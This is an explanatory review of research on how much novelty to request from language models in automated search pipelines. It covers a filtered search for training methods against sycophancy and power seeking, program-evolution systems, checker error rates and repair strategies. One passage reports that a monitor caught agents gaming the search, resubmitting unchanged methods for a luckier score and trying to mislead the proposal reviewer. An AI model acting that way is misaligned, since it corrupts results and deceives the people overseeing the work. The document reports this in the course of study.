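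For each benchmark, the evaluator works out what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 26%, and one that closes 60%, 30% and nothing scores zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

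Without a filter, the agents' methods were much alike. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues therefore reran the search on these two problems with one change. An agent could train a model only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated the method's surprise above 60 out of 100. They told the judge to ignore whether the method would work. On the judge's scale, most solid incremental papers score from 41 to 60, the range for sensible but not obvious adaptations. Scores from 61 to 80 are for combinations that most researchers would not think to try.

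| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of human researchers' ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of winning method, ordinary search | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of winning method, filtered search | 64 | 66 |
| Filtered search on the benchmarks | Better than ordinary | About the same |
| Filtered search in a behavioural audit | Worse than ordinary | Much better |

The rise in novelty was almost guaranteed, since the search excluded any method that the judge found unsurprising. The results for quality are more informative, but they conflict. In the behavioural audit, another model invents scenarios meant to provoke the bad behaviour, talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and scores the trained model's worst behaviour. On power seeking, the filtered search's winner was far safer than the ordinary search's winner at every conversation length. On sycophancy, the filtered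 winner had the higher benchmark score but behaved only slightly better in the audit than a model with no extra training.

Among methods that already do well on a benchmark, a higher benchmark score is a poor predictor of the audit score. For two other problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard. On deception, the audit score (where lower is safer) fell from 8.1 for a method near the bottom to 5.4 for one near the middle, but the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The filtered search's lead on the sycophancy benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

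Each problem also had only one filtered run, compared with one ordinary run. When Chen and colleagues removed other parts of the system on the sycophancy problem, single runs closed between 17.1% and 29.4% of the gap. They warn that results vary more between repeats of the same set-up than between those conditions. With that much noise, one apparent win and one apparent draw could have occurred even if the filter had no effect on either problem. The large audit result on power seeking is harder to dismiss, but it too depends on one winning method.

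### Rejected proposals and the judge who rejects them

Chen and colleagues do not report how many proposals the judge rejected. Each rejection used one turn of the loop, and the agent could resubmit without limit. Their comparison of the filtered and ordinary searches counts only the methods that received a score, so it leaves out the effort spent on rejected proposals. If the judge had rejected three proposals in four, 100 scored methods would have taken 400 proposals. Rejected proposals need no training run, so the extra cost would be mostly for the agent's thinking, at roughly $4 an hour. It is also not known whether surprising methods failed the capability checks more often than ordinary ones, which would show a loss of validity.

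Unlimited resubmission also means that even an ordinary method may pass after enough tries if the judge's ratings vary. Across all the runs, a monitor caught 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer that approves proposals. Chen and colleagues don't report that agents used either tactic on the novelty judge.

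Other automated research systems also filter for novelty, but their standards differ widely. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) surveys these checks. The AI Scientist searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds and discards any idea it has not classified as novel by the end. CoI-Agent, another system for generating research ideas, rejects an idea only if it nearly duplicates an existing paper, and sends that paper back to the model so that it can try again. If the search finds no papers, CoI-Agent counts the idea as novel. The AI Scientist could therefore discard an idea in an obscure field because it reached no decision, while CoI-Agent could accept the same idea because it found no papers to compare it with.

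*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) describes novelty evaluation by language models as unstable. Its human-written test cases are submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The high-novelty group contains accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their area and praised for novelty by most reviewers. The low-novelty group contains rejected papers rated in the bottom tenth and criticised as unoriginal by most reviewers. These groups differ in quality as well as novelty, so a judge could separate them by recognising good papers. Filtering proposals at a threshold of 60 is harder, because many will score just above or below it.

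### Starting the search from different ideas

A simpler way to seek variety is to start the search from several places. Chen and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. They collected seven defences from experienced safety researchers. One type of team received no human idea, another received one idea shared by all five agents, and a third received five different ideas, one per agent. Each type ran seven times.

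To measure variety, a model sorted every proposed method into one of eight families, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the families among eleven neighbouring methods. Entropy is 0 bits when all the methods come from one family and 3 bits when the eight families are equally common. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

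Neither kind of seeding improved the results. The teams with no human idea finished highest on average, but the differences could be due to chance. This experiment had seven runs of each type, so its evidence is firmer than the filter experiment's.

The design of the loop may explain why the variety vanished so quickly. The agents were told to implement their human idea faithfully and then improve it, but they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. They could also see one another's scores and reuse one another's code, so once one agent found a method that scored well, the other four had good reason to adopt it. The novelty filter, by contrast, applied to every proposal, so that search could not drift back to the usual methods after 20 turns.

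Across the ten main searches, the variety of methods that agents tried did not correlate with their scores. On average, a search reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. Chen and colleagues call this early part the exploratory phase, but the methods were only slightly more varied then than later. Early gains are also easier in almost any search, so this timing is weak evidence that exploration produced them.

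### Exploring and refining steps in CodeEvolve

A search can also mix ordinary steps with steps meant to produce something different. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that evolves programs this way. The system makes each new program by editing an earlier one, its parent, in one of two ways.

A refining step favours strong parents, choosing each with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With three programs, the best has a 55% chance of selection, the next 27% and the last 18%. The model also receives the parent's recent ancestors, which encourages small improvements. An exploring step gives every parent an equal chance, leaves out the ancestors, and has another model rewrite the prompt first. About a fifth of the steps explore at first, and the share rises to as much as half when the search stops making progress.

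Assumpção and colleagues counted the results of both kinds of step on three problems, using the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The first problem is to pack 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The second is to place 16 points so that the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest is as low as possible. The third is to construct a function that tightens a mathematical bound known as an autocorrelation inequality. In the table, "improved" means that a program beat a parent that itself ran.

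| Problem | Step | Programs tested | Ran without failing | Improved, among those that ran | Improved, among all tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Refining | 1,663 | 66.5% | 41.7% | 27.7% |
| Circle packing | Exploring | 598 | 31.6% | 26.4% | 3.8% |
| Point placement | Refining | 4,910 | 83.1% | 30.8% | 25.6% |
| Point placement | Exploring | 3,414 | 87.8% | 23.0% | 17.2% |
| Autocorrelation | Refining | 4,753 | 70.5% | 22.0% | 15.5% |
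| Autocorrelation | Exploring | 3,418 | 75.3% | 35.4% | 19.3% |

On circle packing, exploring steps produced a working program less than half as often as refining steps, but on the other two problems they did so slightly more often. Exploring therefore did not consistently reduce validity.

Even the large gap on circle packing may come partly from the parents. For refining steps, multiplying the two middle percentages gives the last column (0.665 × 0.417 = 0.277), which implies that nearly all the parents ran. For exploring steps on circle packing, the same multiplication gives 8.3%, more than twice the actual 3.8%. This implies that just over half of these working programs had a broken parent and so could not count as improvements. A model that starts from broken code has to repair it as well as change it, so more of its attempts will probably fail.

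Assumpção and colleagues warn against comparing the raw improvement rates because a weak parent is easier to improve on than a strong one. They also report the rates separately for the weakest quarter and the fittest quarter of working parents.

| Problem | Step | Improved on weakest parents | Improved on fittest parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Refining | 74% | 13% |
| Circle packing | Exploring | 42% | 0% |
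| Autocorrelation | Refining | 64% | 12% |
| Autocorrelation | Exploring | 59% | 3% |

On the autocorrelation problem, exploring improved on its parents more often than refining did overall (35.4% against 22.0%), but less often within both the weakest group of parents (59% against 64%) and the fittest (3% against 12%). The reversal comes from the mix of parents. For example, if refining took a fifth of its parents from the weakest group and the rest from the fittest, it would improve on 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 12%, or about 22% of them. If exploring took half from each group, it would improve on 0.5 × 59% + 0.5 × 3%, or 31%.

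Assumpção and colleagues conclude that exploring steps are useful for weak programs and refining steps for strong ones. The table supports the claim about strong programs better than the claim about weak ones, because refining beat exploring on weak programs too. But the table counts immediate improvements, which are not the main purpose of exploring. A program that scores below its parent could still contain an idea that later refining turns into a record, and these counts would miss it.

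Other tests suggest that variety does help this search when it comes from examples. On circle packing, the search beat the best result that Google DeepMind had reported for AlphaEvolve when the model was shown two or three other programs for inspiration, but not when it was shown only a program's ancestors. CodeEvolve also keeps several separate populations of programs and copies good ones between them. It did best when each population exchanged programs with only two neighbours. Letting all the populations exchange programs was little better than keeping them apart, which Assumpção and colleagues attribute to a loss of diversity. These comparisons used three runs each on a single problem.

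### Searches that succeeded through small improvements

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether searches with more novel candidates end up with better ones. The researchers ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, writing prompts for another model and designing rules for packing items into bins. They ran each combination of model and task twice, for 30 generations each time. The models were mostly from 2023 to early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama and Mistral.

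The researchers measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate in the search. For routes, the distance between two candidates is the share of direct links between cities that the two routes do not have in common. They also recorded each breakthrough, a generation that beat the best score so far. The table shows how well each measure, taken alone, predicted the final score. A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that searches one standard deviation higher on the measure had final scores half a standard deviation higher on average.

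| Measure | Coefficient | Variation in final scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Novelty in the first generation | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Model's score without any search | 0.32 | 10.3% |
| Share of generations with a breakthrough | 0.45 | 19.8% |

Novelty predicted almost nothing. The result for breakthroughs is less impressive than it looks, because searches with more breakthroughs would tend to finish higher even if nothing else differed. Every model started from the same candidates, and a search's final score is its starting score plus the gains from its breakthroughs.

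A finer measure partly avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a valid new candidate beat the parents shown in its prompt, whether or not it set a record. This refinement rate was the strongest predictor of all, with a coefficient of 0.53 after allowing for the model's score without search and the size of its changes. Models that made larger changes tended to finish lower, apparently because those changes less often led to an improvement, since the link vanished once the calculation included the refinement rate. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which refined candidates reliably, had the best average final score (81.6 out of 100). GPT-4o scored 77.4, although it was better without any search (53.3 against 42.8).

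Novelty did help under one condition. Within a generation, the effect of one standard deviation more novelty on the chance of a breakthrough was about:

0.070 − 0.090 × *H*

Here *H* is how widely the generation's candidates are spread, in standard deviations from the average. The effect is 0.16 when the candidates are tightly clustered (*H* = −1) and −0.02 when they are widely scattered (*H* = 1). A new idea was more useful when the rest of the search stayed close to what already worked. All these effects are small, and the benefit of novelty by itself did not carry over to the next generation.

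To test whether refinement causes success, Zhang and colleagues had a weaker refiner produce some of the candidates in each generation. They paired models that scored similarly when used without search. On city routes and bin packing, results fell steadily as the weaker refiner's share rose. On prompt writing, the fall was smaller and less regular. They acknowledge that replacing one model with another changes more than its skill at refinement. They did not test novelty in a similar way by asking the same model to be more or less unusual, so their results on novelty describe a trait of the searches, not the effect of an instruction.

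### Fifty ways to ask for a change

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) varied the wording of the request in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked a model to modify a small program, then to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program without scoring it, so any loss of variety had to come from the model and its prompt. The programs control an agent on a grid with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?".

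The researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 versions of one line in the prompt and left the rest unchanged. They counted the different programs in each chain and the different skeletons, meaning the program's structure without its details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing". The table gives the number of programs, then the number of skeletons, for chains that began with a small, medium or large program.

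| Wording in the prompt | Small start | Medium start | Large start |
|---|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 249, 142 | 162, 86 | 278, 168 |
| "creatively modified program" | 190, 75 | 178, 59 | 218, 85 |
| "with structural changes" | 124, 47 | 135, 55 | 133, 48 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 41, 10 | 50, 7 | 119, 4 |
| "a small mutation applied" | 37, 3 | 33, 1 | 224, 3 |
| "slightly altered version" | 4, 2 | 41, 3 | 221, 5 |

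With the small program, a request for exploratory changes produced about 60 times as many different programs as a request for a slight alteration. With the large program, the two requests produced similar numbers of programs, but the request for a slight alteration led to only five skeletons because the model was swapping details inside a few fixed structures. Most of the 50 prompts had this effect, and a typical chain went through only about ten skeletons. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

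Some of the differences could not be predicted from the prompts' wording. A prompt that asked for a program that "introduces a change to the existing structure" produced 28 programs from the small start, while one asking for "structural changes" produced 124. Results from a single chain can also be unrepresentative. When Gurkan and colleagues ran the exploratory prompt 30 times from the medium program, it averaged 269 programs and 140 skeletons, far above the 162 and 86 in the table. The averages for three cautious prompts stayed low, at 44 to 52 programs, so the contrast between exploratory and cautious prompts is reliable.

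The choice of model mattered as much as the wording of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, a new one at every step. The models ranked in much the same order under each of four prompts, but the researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt.

This variety may not be useful. Replacing random parts of the program, without a language model, produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons, almost the same as the exploratory prompt. Gurkan and colleagues did not measure whether any of the programs controlled the agent well. They also sent invalid programs back to the model for correction up to five times, and then to another model if necessary, so the counts would not show whether the exploratory prompt caused more errors.

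### Filters, instructions and observed novelty

The trajectory analysis and the power-seeking study compare candidates with different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the power-seeking study, where the search that had to be novel found a much safer method, the judge compared each method with published research. Zhang and colleagues compared each candidate with earlier ones in the same search. An agent could find a training method that no paper describes and then spend the next 20 turns adjusting it. Each version would pass the judge's filter as surprising, yet be very close to the one before. That search would be novel only by the first measure, and it would improve steadily, as the successful searches in the trajectory analysis did.

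The source of the novelty differs too. In the trajectory analysis, it came from differences between models, and a weak model may produce unusual candidates because it fails to build on the parents in its prompt. A capable model asked for exploratory changes may depart from the parent because of the request, even though it could have built on the parent. The poor record of the first kind of novelty is therefore weak evidence about the second. The mutation chains show that asking for exploratory changes can greatly increase variety, but a search also needs some of the new programs to score well, and the programs in the chains were not scored.

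A filter inside a loop also acts like an instruction. The agents in the filtered search kept a record of what they had tried and could rewrite a rejected method until it passed, so they had a reason to add unusual parts to methods that would have worked without them. A single pass of the same filter would have discarded those methods.

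## Choosing how much novelty to ask for in a pipeline

A pipeline is a program that asks a model for many proposals, checks them and keeps the best one. The builder has to decide how strongly to ask for novelty, and the studies so far don't support one answer for every task. The choice depends on the validity rate, the average and spread of quality among valid proposals, and how many proposals the budget allows. It also depends on the resources each check uses and the harm a bad proposal would do if it passed the checks.

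The next two parts use arithmetic to show how these quantities combine. Most of the results are calculated from stated assumptions rather than measured. Measured figures are given with the name of the study they come from.

### The best of many proposals

Suppose the scores of valid proposals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. Each score then equals μ + σ*Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of *m* valid proposals scores μ plus σ times the largest of *m* such draws. A pipeline that generates *n* proposals with a validity rate of *v* gets *vn* valid ones on average, so:

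expected best score ≈ μ + σ × *E*(*vn*)

*E*(*m*) is the average of the largest of *m* draws. It rises slowly, from 1.163 for 5 draws to 1.485 for 9, 2.249 for 50 and 2.470 for 90. The table applies the formula to two invented prompts.

| | Plain prompt | Novelty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | 90% | 50% |
| Mean score of valid proposals | 50 | 46 |
| Spread of valid proposals | 5 | 10 |
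| Expected best of 10 proposals | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Expected best of 100 proposals | 62.3 | 68.5 |

The prompts score about the same with ten proposals, but the novelty prompt leads by six points with a hundred. With a hundred proposals, its doubled spread adds about 11 points, while its lower mean subtracts 4 and its lower validity rate subtracts about 1. A low validity rate has little effect when plenty of valid proposals remain.

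The formula slightly overestimates the novelty prompt's expected best in small batches because it treats the number of valid proposals as fixed. If that number varies by chance, and a batch with no valid proposal counts as zero, the novelty prompt's expected best of ten falls to about 57.1, while the plain prompt's stays at 57.4.

The novelty prompt's lead depends on its wider spread. If its spread were 5, like the plain prompt's, its expected best would be only 51.8 with ten proposals and 57.2 with a hundred, well below the plain prompt in both cases. Its spread must be about 9.8 with ten proposals, or 7.3 with a hundred, to match the plain prompt.

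More novel ideas don't always vary more in quality. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. Raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel, but the spread in quality was about the same. The students' ideas had a lower average purchase probability, 40.4% against 46.4% and 49.3% for two sets of GPT-4 ideas, and made up only 5 of the best 40. The study compared people with a model, so it doesn't measure the effect of asking a model for novelty, but it shows that a more novel source can produce fewer of the best ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) notes that prompts that increase variety may lower quality, and that researchers had yet to show that the best idea improves.

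Near-duplicates also weaken the argument for large batches, because a repeated idea is not a new draw. The largest of 4,000 independent draws would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 200, roughly the number of distinct ideas Si and colleagues had left on each topic after removing duplicates, would be only about 2.7 above.

The plain prompt is better when there are resources to check only a few proposals. With batches of two, a quarter of the novelty prompt's batches contain nothing valid. Counting those batches as zero, its expected best score is 35.9, against 51.8 for the plain prompt. Going from 10 proposals to 100 adds about 11 points under the novelty prompt and 5 under the plain one. The 90 extra checks are therefore worthwhile only if an average gain of about 0.12 points per check under the novelty prompt, or 0.05 under the plain one, justifies the resources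 each check uses.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker is imperfect and passes every valid proposal but also 10% of invalid ones. Out of 100 proposals, the plain prompt produces 90 valid ones and 10 invalid ones, of which one passes. Invalid proposals then make up 1 in 91 of those accepted, or 1.1%. The novelty prompt produces 50 valid ones and 50 invalid ones, of which five pass, so invalid proposals make up 5 in 55, or 9.1%. That share is about eight times as high with the same checker, because the novelty prompt produces more invalid proposals and fewer valid ones.

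This can cancel the benefit of a wider spread. If the chosen proposal is bad as often as the average accepted one, and a bad choice is worth nothing, the novelty prompt's expected result with 100 proposals falls from 68.5 to about 62.3, while the plain prompt's falls from 62.3 to 61.7. If a bad choice also does 100 points of harm, the novelty prompt's expected result falls to about 53 and the plain prompt's to about 61.

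Generating more proposals doesn't help with this problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a pipeline that picks at random among the proposals that pass:

chance of a valid choice = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

Here *a* is the chance that a proposal is valid and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all. For the novelty prompt, *a* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.55. The chance of a valid choice is 72.5% with two proposals and 89.2% with five, but more proposals can't raise it above 90.9%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when wrongly accepted answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

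Real checkers can be far worse than the invented one. Iyengar analysed eight language models judging mathematics answers and found that, on average, they accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, 5.7% of accepted proposals would be bad under the plain prompt and 35% under the novelty prompt. Taking a majority vote among more judges barely changed the results in mathematics, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine votes instead of one raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

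A checker's error rate also depends on what it checks. On a standard set of programming problems, wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, while wrong programs from GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. Iyengar concludes that users should remeasure a checker's error rate whenever they change the model. It seems sensible to do the same after adding a novelty instruction, since unusual proposals may fail in ways that the tests don't cover, but no study cited here has measured this.

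### Splitting the budget between new and refined ideas

A pipeline can split its batch between the two prompts, which is reasonable when nobody yet knows the novelty prompt's spread. If each of the two invented prompts gets 50 of the 100 proposals, the novelty half alone has an expected best of 65.7, about 3 points less than if all 100 used the novelty prompt. But the plain half protects against a wrong guess about the spread. If the novelty prompt's spread turned out to be only 5, the plain half would still have an expected best of about 61, compared with 57.2 for a batch made entirely with the novelty prompt.

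In a search that builds on earlier results, the split can also change over time, as it did in the automated executor's search, where the share built on successful ideas gradually grew. Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *AdaEvolve*, let recent progress set the split. Like CodeEvolve, their system either explores or refines at each step, and its exploring prompt asks for something unlike earlier programs. The chance of exploring is:

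0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √*G*)

*G* is a running average of the squared relative improvements, so it is near zero when the search is stuck. A tiny constant that prevents numerical problems is left out here.

Cemri and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed 30% chance of exploring, running each three times. On packing 26 circles into a square, the average score was 2.629 with the rule and 2.591 without it. On designing a filter for noisy data, the average was 0.718 with the rule and 0.681 without it. The second gap may be overstated, because in the paper's main results 0.718 is the best of three runs and their average is 0.698.

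The adaptive and fixed systems differ in how much they explore as well as when. Under the formula, a search that improved its best score by 10% at every step would have a *G* of 0.01 and would still explore about 65% of the time. The adaptive system therefore probably explored about twice as often as the fixed one, and a fixed rate of 65% might have done just as well.

Another part of the same system made a larger difference. When all progress stalls, a separate model call examines the failed attempts and suggests a specific new approach, such as replacing a greedy method (one that always takes the best immediate step) with dynamic programming. Without these suggestions, the scores fell to 2.521 and 0.548, the worst of the versions tested. One circle-packing run had been stuck at 2.541 for several steps before a suggestion to use a standard numerical optimiser raised the score to 2.610 in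 the next step. These results support asking for a named alternative when a search is stuck, a more specific request than asking for something unusual.

Two related systems adapt other settings. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) varies how many different programs the model writes in one response. The number starts at five, rises by two after three rounds without a useful result, and falls by two after three successful rounds in a row. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite the whole search strategy when progress stops, and reports better results than earlier systems on 96% of its mathematics and systems tasks. Both changes affect more than novelty, so neither result indicates how much novelty to request.

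### Removing near-duplicates before testing

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, use a novelty filter in an evolutionary search for programs. It works in three steps:

1. Convert the part of the program that the model may change into an embedding.
2. Compare it with the embeddings of earlier programs in the same population.
3. If the highest similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, ask a language model whether the new program is meaningfully different, and reject it if not.

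On circle packing, Lange and colleagues compared no filter, the embedding filter alone, and the embedding filter combined with the language model. The embedding filter improved results substantially, and adding the language model improved them only a little more. A user can therefore start with the embedding filter alone, which is cheaper.

This filter removes only near-copies, so it encourages strange features less than the August 2026 filter for surprising training methods did. In the formula for the best score, it increases the number of distinct draws per test, which helps most when each test uses a lot of resources.

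But removing copies doesn't guarantee large changes. Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to improve programs that another system had written for ten programming contests. Scores rose by about 2.3% on average, but the new programs often stayed close to the originals. The researchers acknowledge that the system has little automatic control over how much it explores.

### Large changes followed by cheap variants

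A new approach may score badly at first only because its details need adjusting. Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, deals with this by following each large change with several small ones. By default, the search does the following after every ten tests:

1. It sorts the programs found so far into three groups by how they are built or behave, and takes the best from each.
2. It shows these to a stronger model and asks for a fundamentally different approach.
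3. It tests the new program and keeps it if it beats the best program of its kind.
4. A cheaper model then writes three variants that keep the new approach but change constants, thresholds and other details.

Small models make about 90% of the changes. Tanveer compared three versions of the system, each with a budget of $0.50 and three runs per problem. The three problems were to order database transactions so that they conflict less, schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that may shut down without warning, and spread the parts of a large AI model evenly across processors.

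| Problem | Full system | Small model only | Both models, no requests for large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction ordering | 64.7 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Cloud scheduling | 51.6 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| Spreading work across processors | 63.9 | 57.2 | 60.5 |

Tanveer explains the first row by saying that requests for large changes are wasted when small improvements are enough. But the version with only the small model still made those requests at the same intervals, and sent them to the small model. The last column is therefore the fairest test of the requests, because that version used both models in roughly the same proportions as the full system but never asked for a large change. The full system did better than that version on spreading work, slightly better on cloud scheduling and worse on transaction ordering. The individual runs overlap on all three problems, so the benefit of asking for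 large changes remains uncertain.

The results give clearer evidence that the stronger model should make the large changes. On the task of spreading work across processors, all three runs that used only the small model stopped at about 57.2 with nearly identical programs, even though the system kept prompting it for different approaches. The stronger model found approaches that the small one never reached.

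LEVI also introduces variety at the start by instructing the stronger model to write several programs, each using a different algorithm from the ones before. It keeps even those that score poorly. Without these starting programs, the final score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on transaction ordering and from 50.2 to 42.3 on cloud scheduling. In the earlier experiment with jailbreaks, however, starting from different ideas didn't help, and the variety soon disappeared. The difference may be that LEVI stores the best program of each kind separately, so a high-scoring approach can't replace all the others. But the version without the varied start also lost the calibration that decides which programs count as different kinds, which may account for some of the drop in scores.

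### Repairing a failure or starting again

When a proposal fails a check, the pipeline can ask the model to repair it or write a new one. If both attempts take the same resources and repaired proposals are as good as new ones, repair is better when its success rate is higher than the validity rate of new proposals. In the invented example, repairs would have to succeed more than 90% of the time with the plain prompt, but only more than 50% with the novelty prompt. Repair should therefore be more useful when the pipeline asks for novelty, although this follows from the assumptions and no study has tested it.

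Measurements of repair have given conflicting results. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small models up to eight more tries at each programming problem they had failed. In one condition, the model saw its failed program and the test results. In another, it saw only the original problem again. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end.

| Model size | Repair using test results | Fresh attempt |
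|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| 3 billion | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| 7 billion | 81.0% | 82.0% |

Fresh attempts did better than repair at the two smaller sizes and about equally well at the largest, and they used fewer tokens at every size. When a model was given its failed program, it often wrote nearly the same one again. Verma found that this repetition did less harm when the model's first attempts were better, so repair may work better in stronger models.

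Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, found a similar result in models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Fresh attempts succeeded 10.1% of the time, while rewriting only the lines the tests pointed to succeeded 4.4% of the time. Almost half of those rewrites reproduced the deleted code exactly. This repair method is restrictive, because the model could change only a short stretch of the program. It was also rarely possible, because the tests a user would normally have could locate the fault in only 9% of failed programs.

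*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) is more favourable to repair. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, received their error messages and had up to four chances to fix each program. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of problems and 16 to 30 on another, mostly in the first two rounds. These gains are relative to a single attempt, so they include the benefit of trying again. In a separate comparison of token use, repair performed better relative to fresh attempts as models became more capable. Models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of logical errors. A reasonable but untested rule is to repair simple mistakes and replace proposals whose logic is wrong.

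Another reason to consider repairing an unusual proposal is that a repair may keep the unusual idea, which a fresh attempt discards. The tendency to stay close to the failed program hurt the models' performance in Verma's experiment, but it could be useful when only a detail is broken.

Sun and Shi (2026), in *Breaking Validity-Induced Boundaries to Expand Algorithm Search Space*, deliberately broke programs by deleting a random part of one or swapping parts between two, and then asked a model to repair the result. They added this step to three existing search systems and tested the programs on packing items into bins and finding short routes between cities. Results improved in 24 of 27 comparisons, and token use on the route problem fell by 18% to 45%.

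Sun and Shi acknowledge that performance was unstable from run to run. They also did not test a version that made random changes without breaking the program, so the gains may come from the random changes rather than from repairing invalid code.

### Keeping the hard constraints separate

An instruction to be novel can leave unclear which parts of the task the model may change. LEVI's prompt for large changes addresses this by following the request for a different strategy with a separate list of requirements. The program must keep the exact function signature (its name, inputs and outputs), use only permitted libraries, and be complete. This limits the request for novelty to the algorithm.

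Tanveer did not test the separate list by removing it, so the advice to use one is based on reasoning. *LDC* provides the closest measured support, since adjusting the weight on novelty and feasibility from sentence to sentence improved both. However, stating the constraints does not guarantee quality. The novelty prompt for household problems stated them, and quality still fell.

### A small pilot

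The quantities in the formula differ between tasks, so measuring them in a pilot is the most reliable way to choose a prompt. Iyengar used such a pilot to divide a budget between models, attempts and checks. The pilot typically used 8 to 64 labelled answers per task, and the resulting choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice on new tasks. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Iyengar did not compare prompts that ask for different amounts of novelty, but the same approach should work if each prompt is treated as a separate model.

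A small version could use 20 typical tasks and ten proposals per task from each of three prompts:

- the plain prompt, with all the constraints
- the same prompt plus one sentence asking for an unusual approach
- the second prompt plus a separate list of the hard constraints at the end

The model, its settings and the tasks should be the same for all three prompts. The difference in results between the first two prompts measures the effect of the request, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the list. Using the same tasks also removes much of the error from the comparison. In one of Iyengar's tests, predictions of the success rate were off by as much as 11 points on average, but the chosen plan was only 0.5 points below the best because most of the error affected every plan equally.

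The pilot should log every proposal, including those that fail, along with:

- the constraint it broke, if any
- the checker's decision and the quality score
- the cost of writing and checking it
- its similarity to earlier proposals for the same task
- the result of any repair

A split batch or a duplicate filter doesn't need its own prompt, since the user can work out its effect from these records. For example, to estimate the best of five proposals, the user can take every possible group of five from a task's ten proposals and average the best score in each group, which is the same idea as pass@k. The spread should be calculated from proposals for the same task, because differences between easy and hard tasks don't help a pipeline that has to solve one particular task. For batches larger than ten, the user has to rely on the formula, which assumes a bell curve and will be too optimistic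 if scores have a ceiling.

With 200 proposals per prompt, a measured validity rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or more if proposals for the same task tend to fail together. To test the checker, someone should examine about 50 accepted proposals from each prompt by a stricter method, such as extra tests or an expert's review. Even if all 50 are good, up to about 6% of accepted proposals could still be bad, so a task where failures do serious harm needs a larger sample. A few rejected proposals are worth examining too, in case the checker rejects good ideas because they are unfamiliar.

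The user can stop testing a prompt early if none of its first 30 proposals is valid, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if the prompt's true validity rate were 10%. Otherwise, fixing the number of proposals in advance is better than stopping when the preferred prompt happens to be ahead. If two prompts are still too close to tell which is better, the user can divide the first real batch between them and keep logging the results.

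The full pipeline needs a different stopping rule. When any valid answer will do, it can stop at the first one that passes. In Iyengar's programming tests, stopping there gave about the same success rate for 5% to 25% less money. When the aim is the best score, the pipeline should stop once another batch would cost more than the likely improvement is worth. Under the invented novelty prompt, going from 100 proposals to 200 raises the expected best score by only about 2.6 points.
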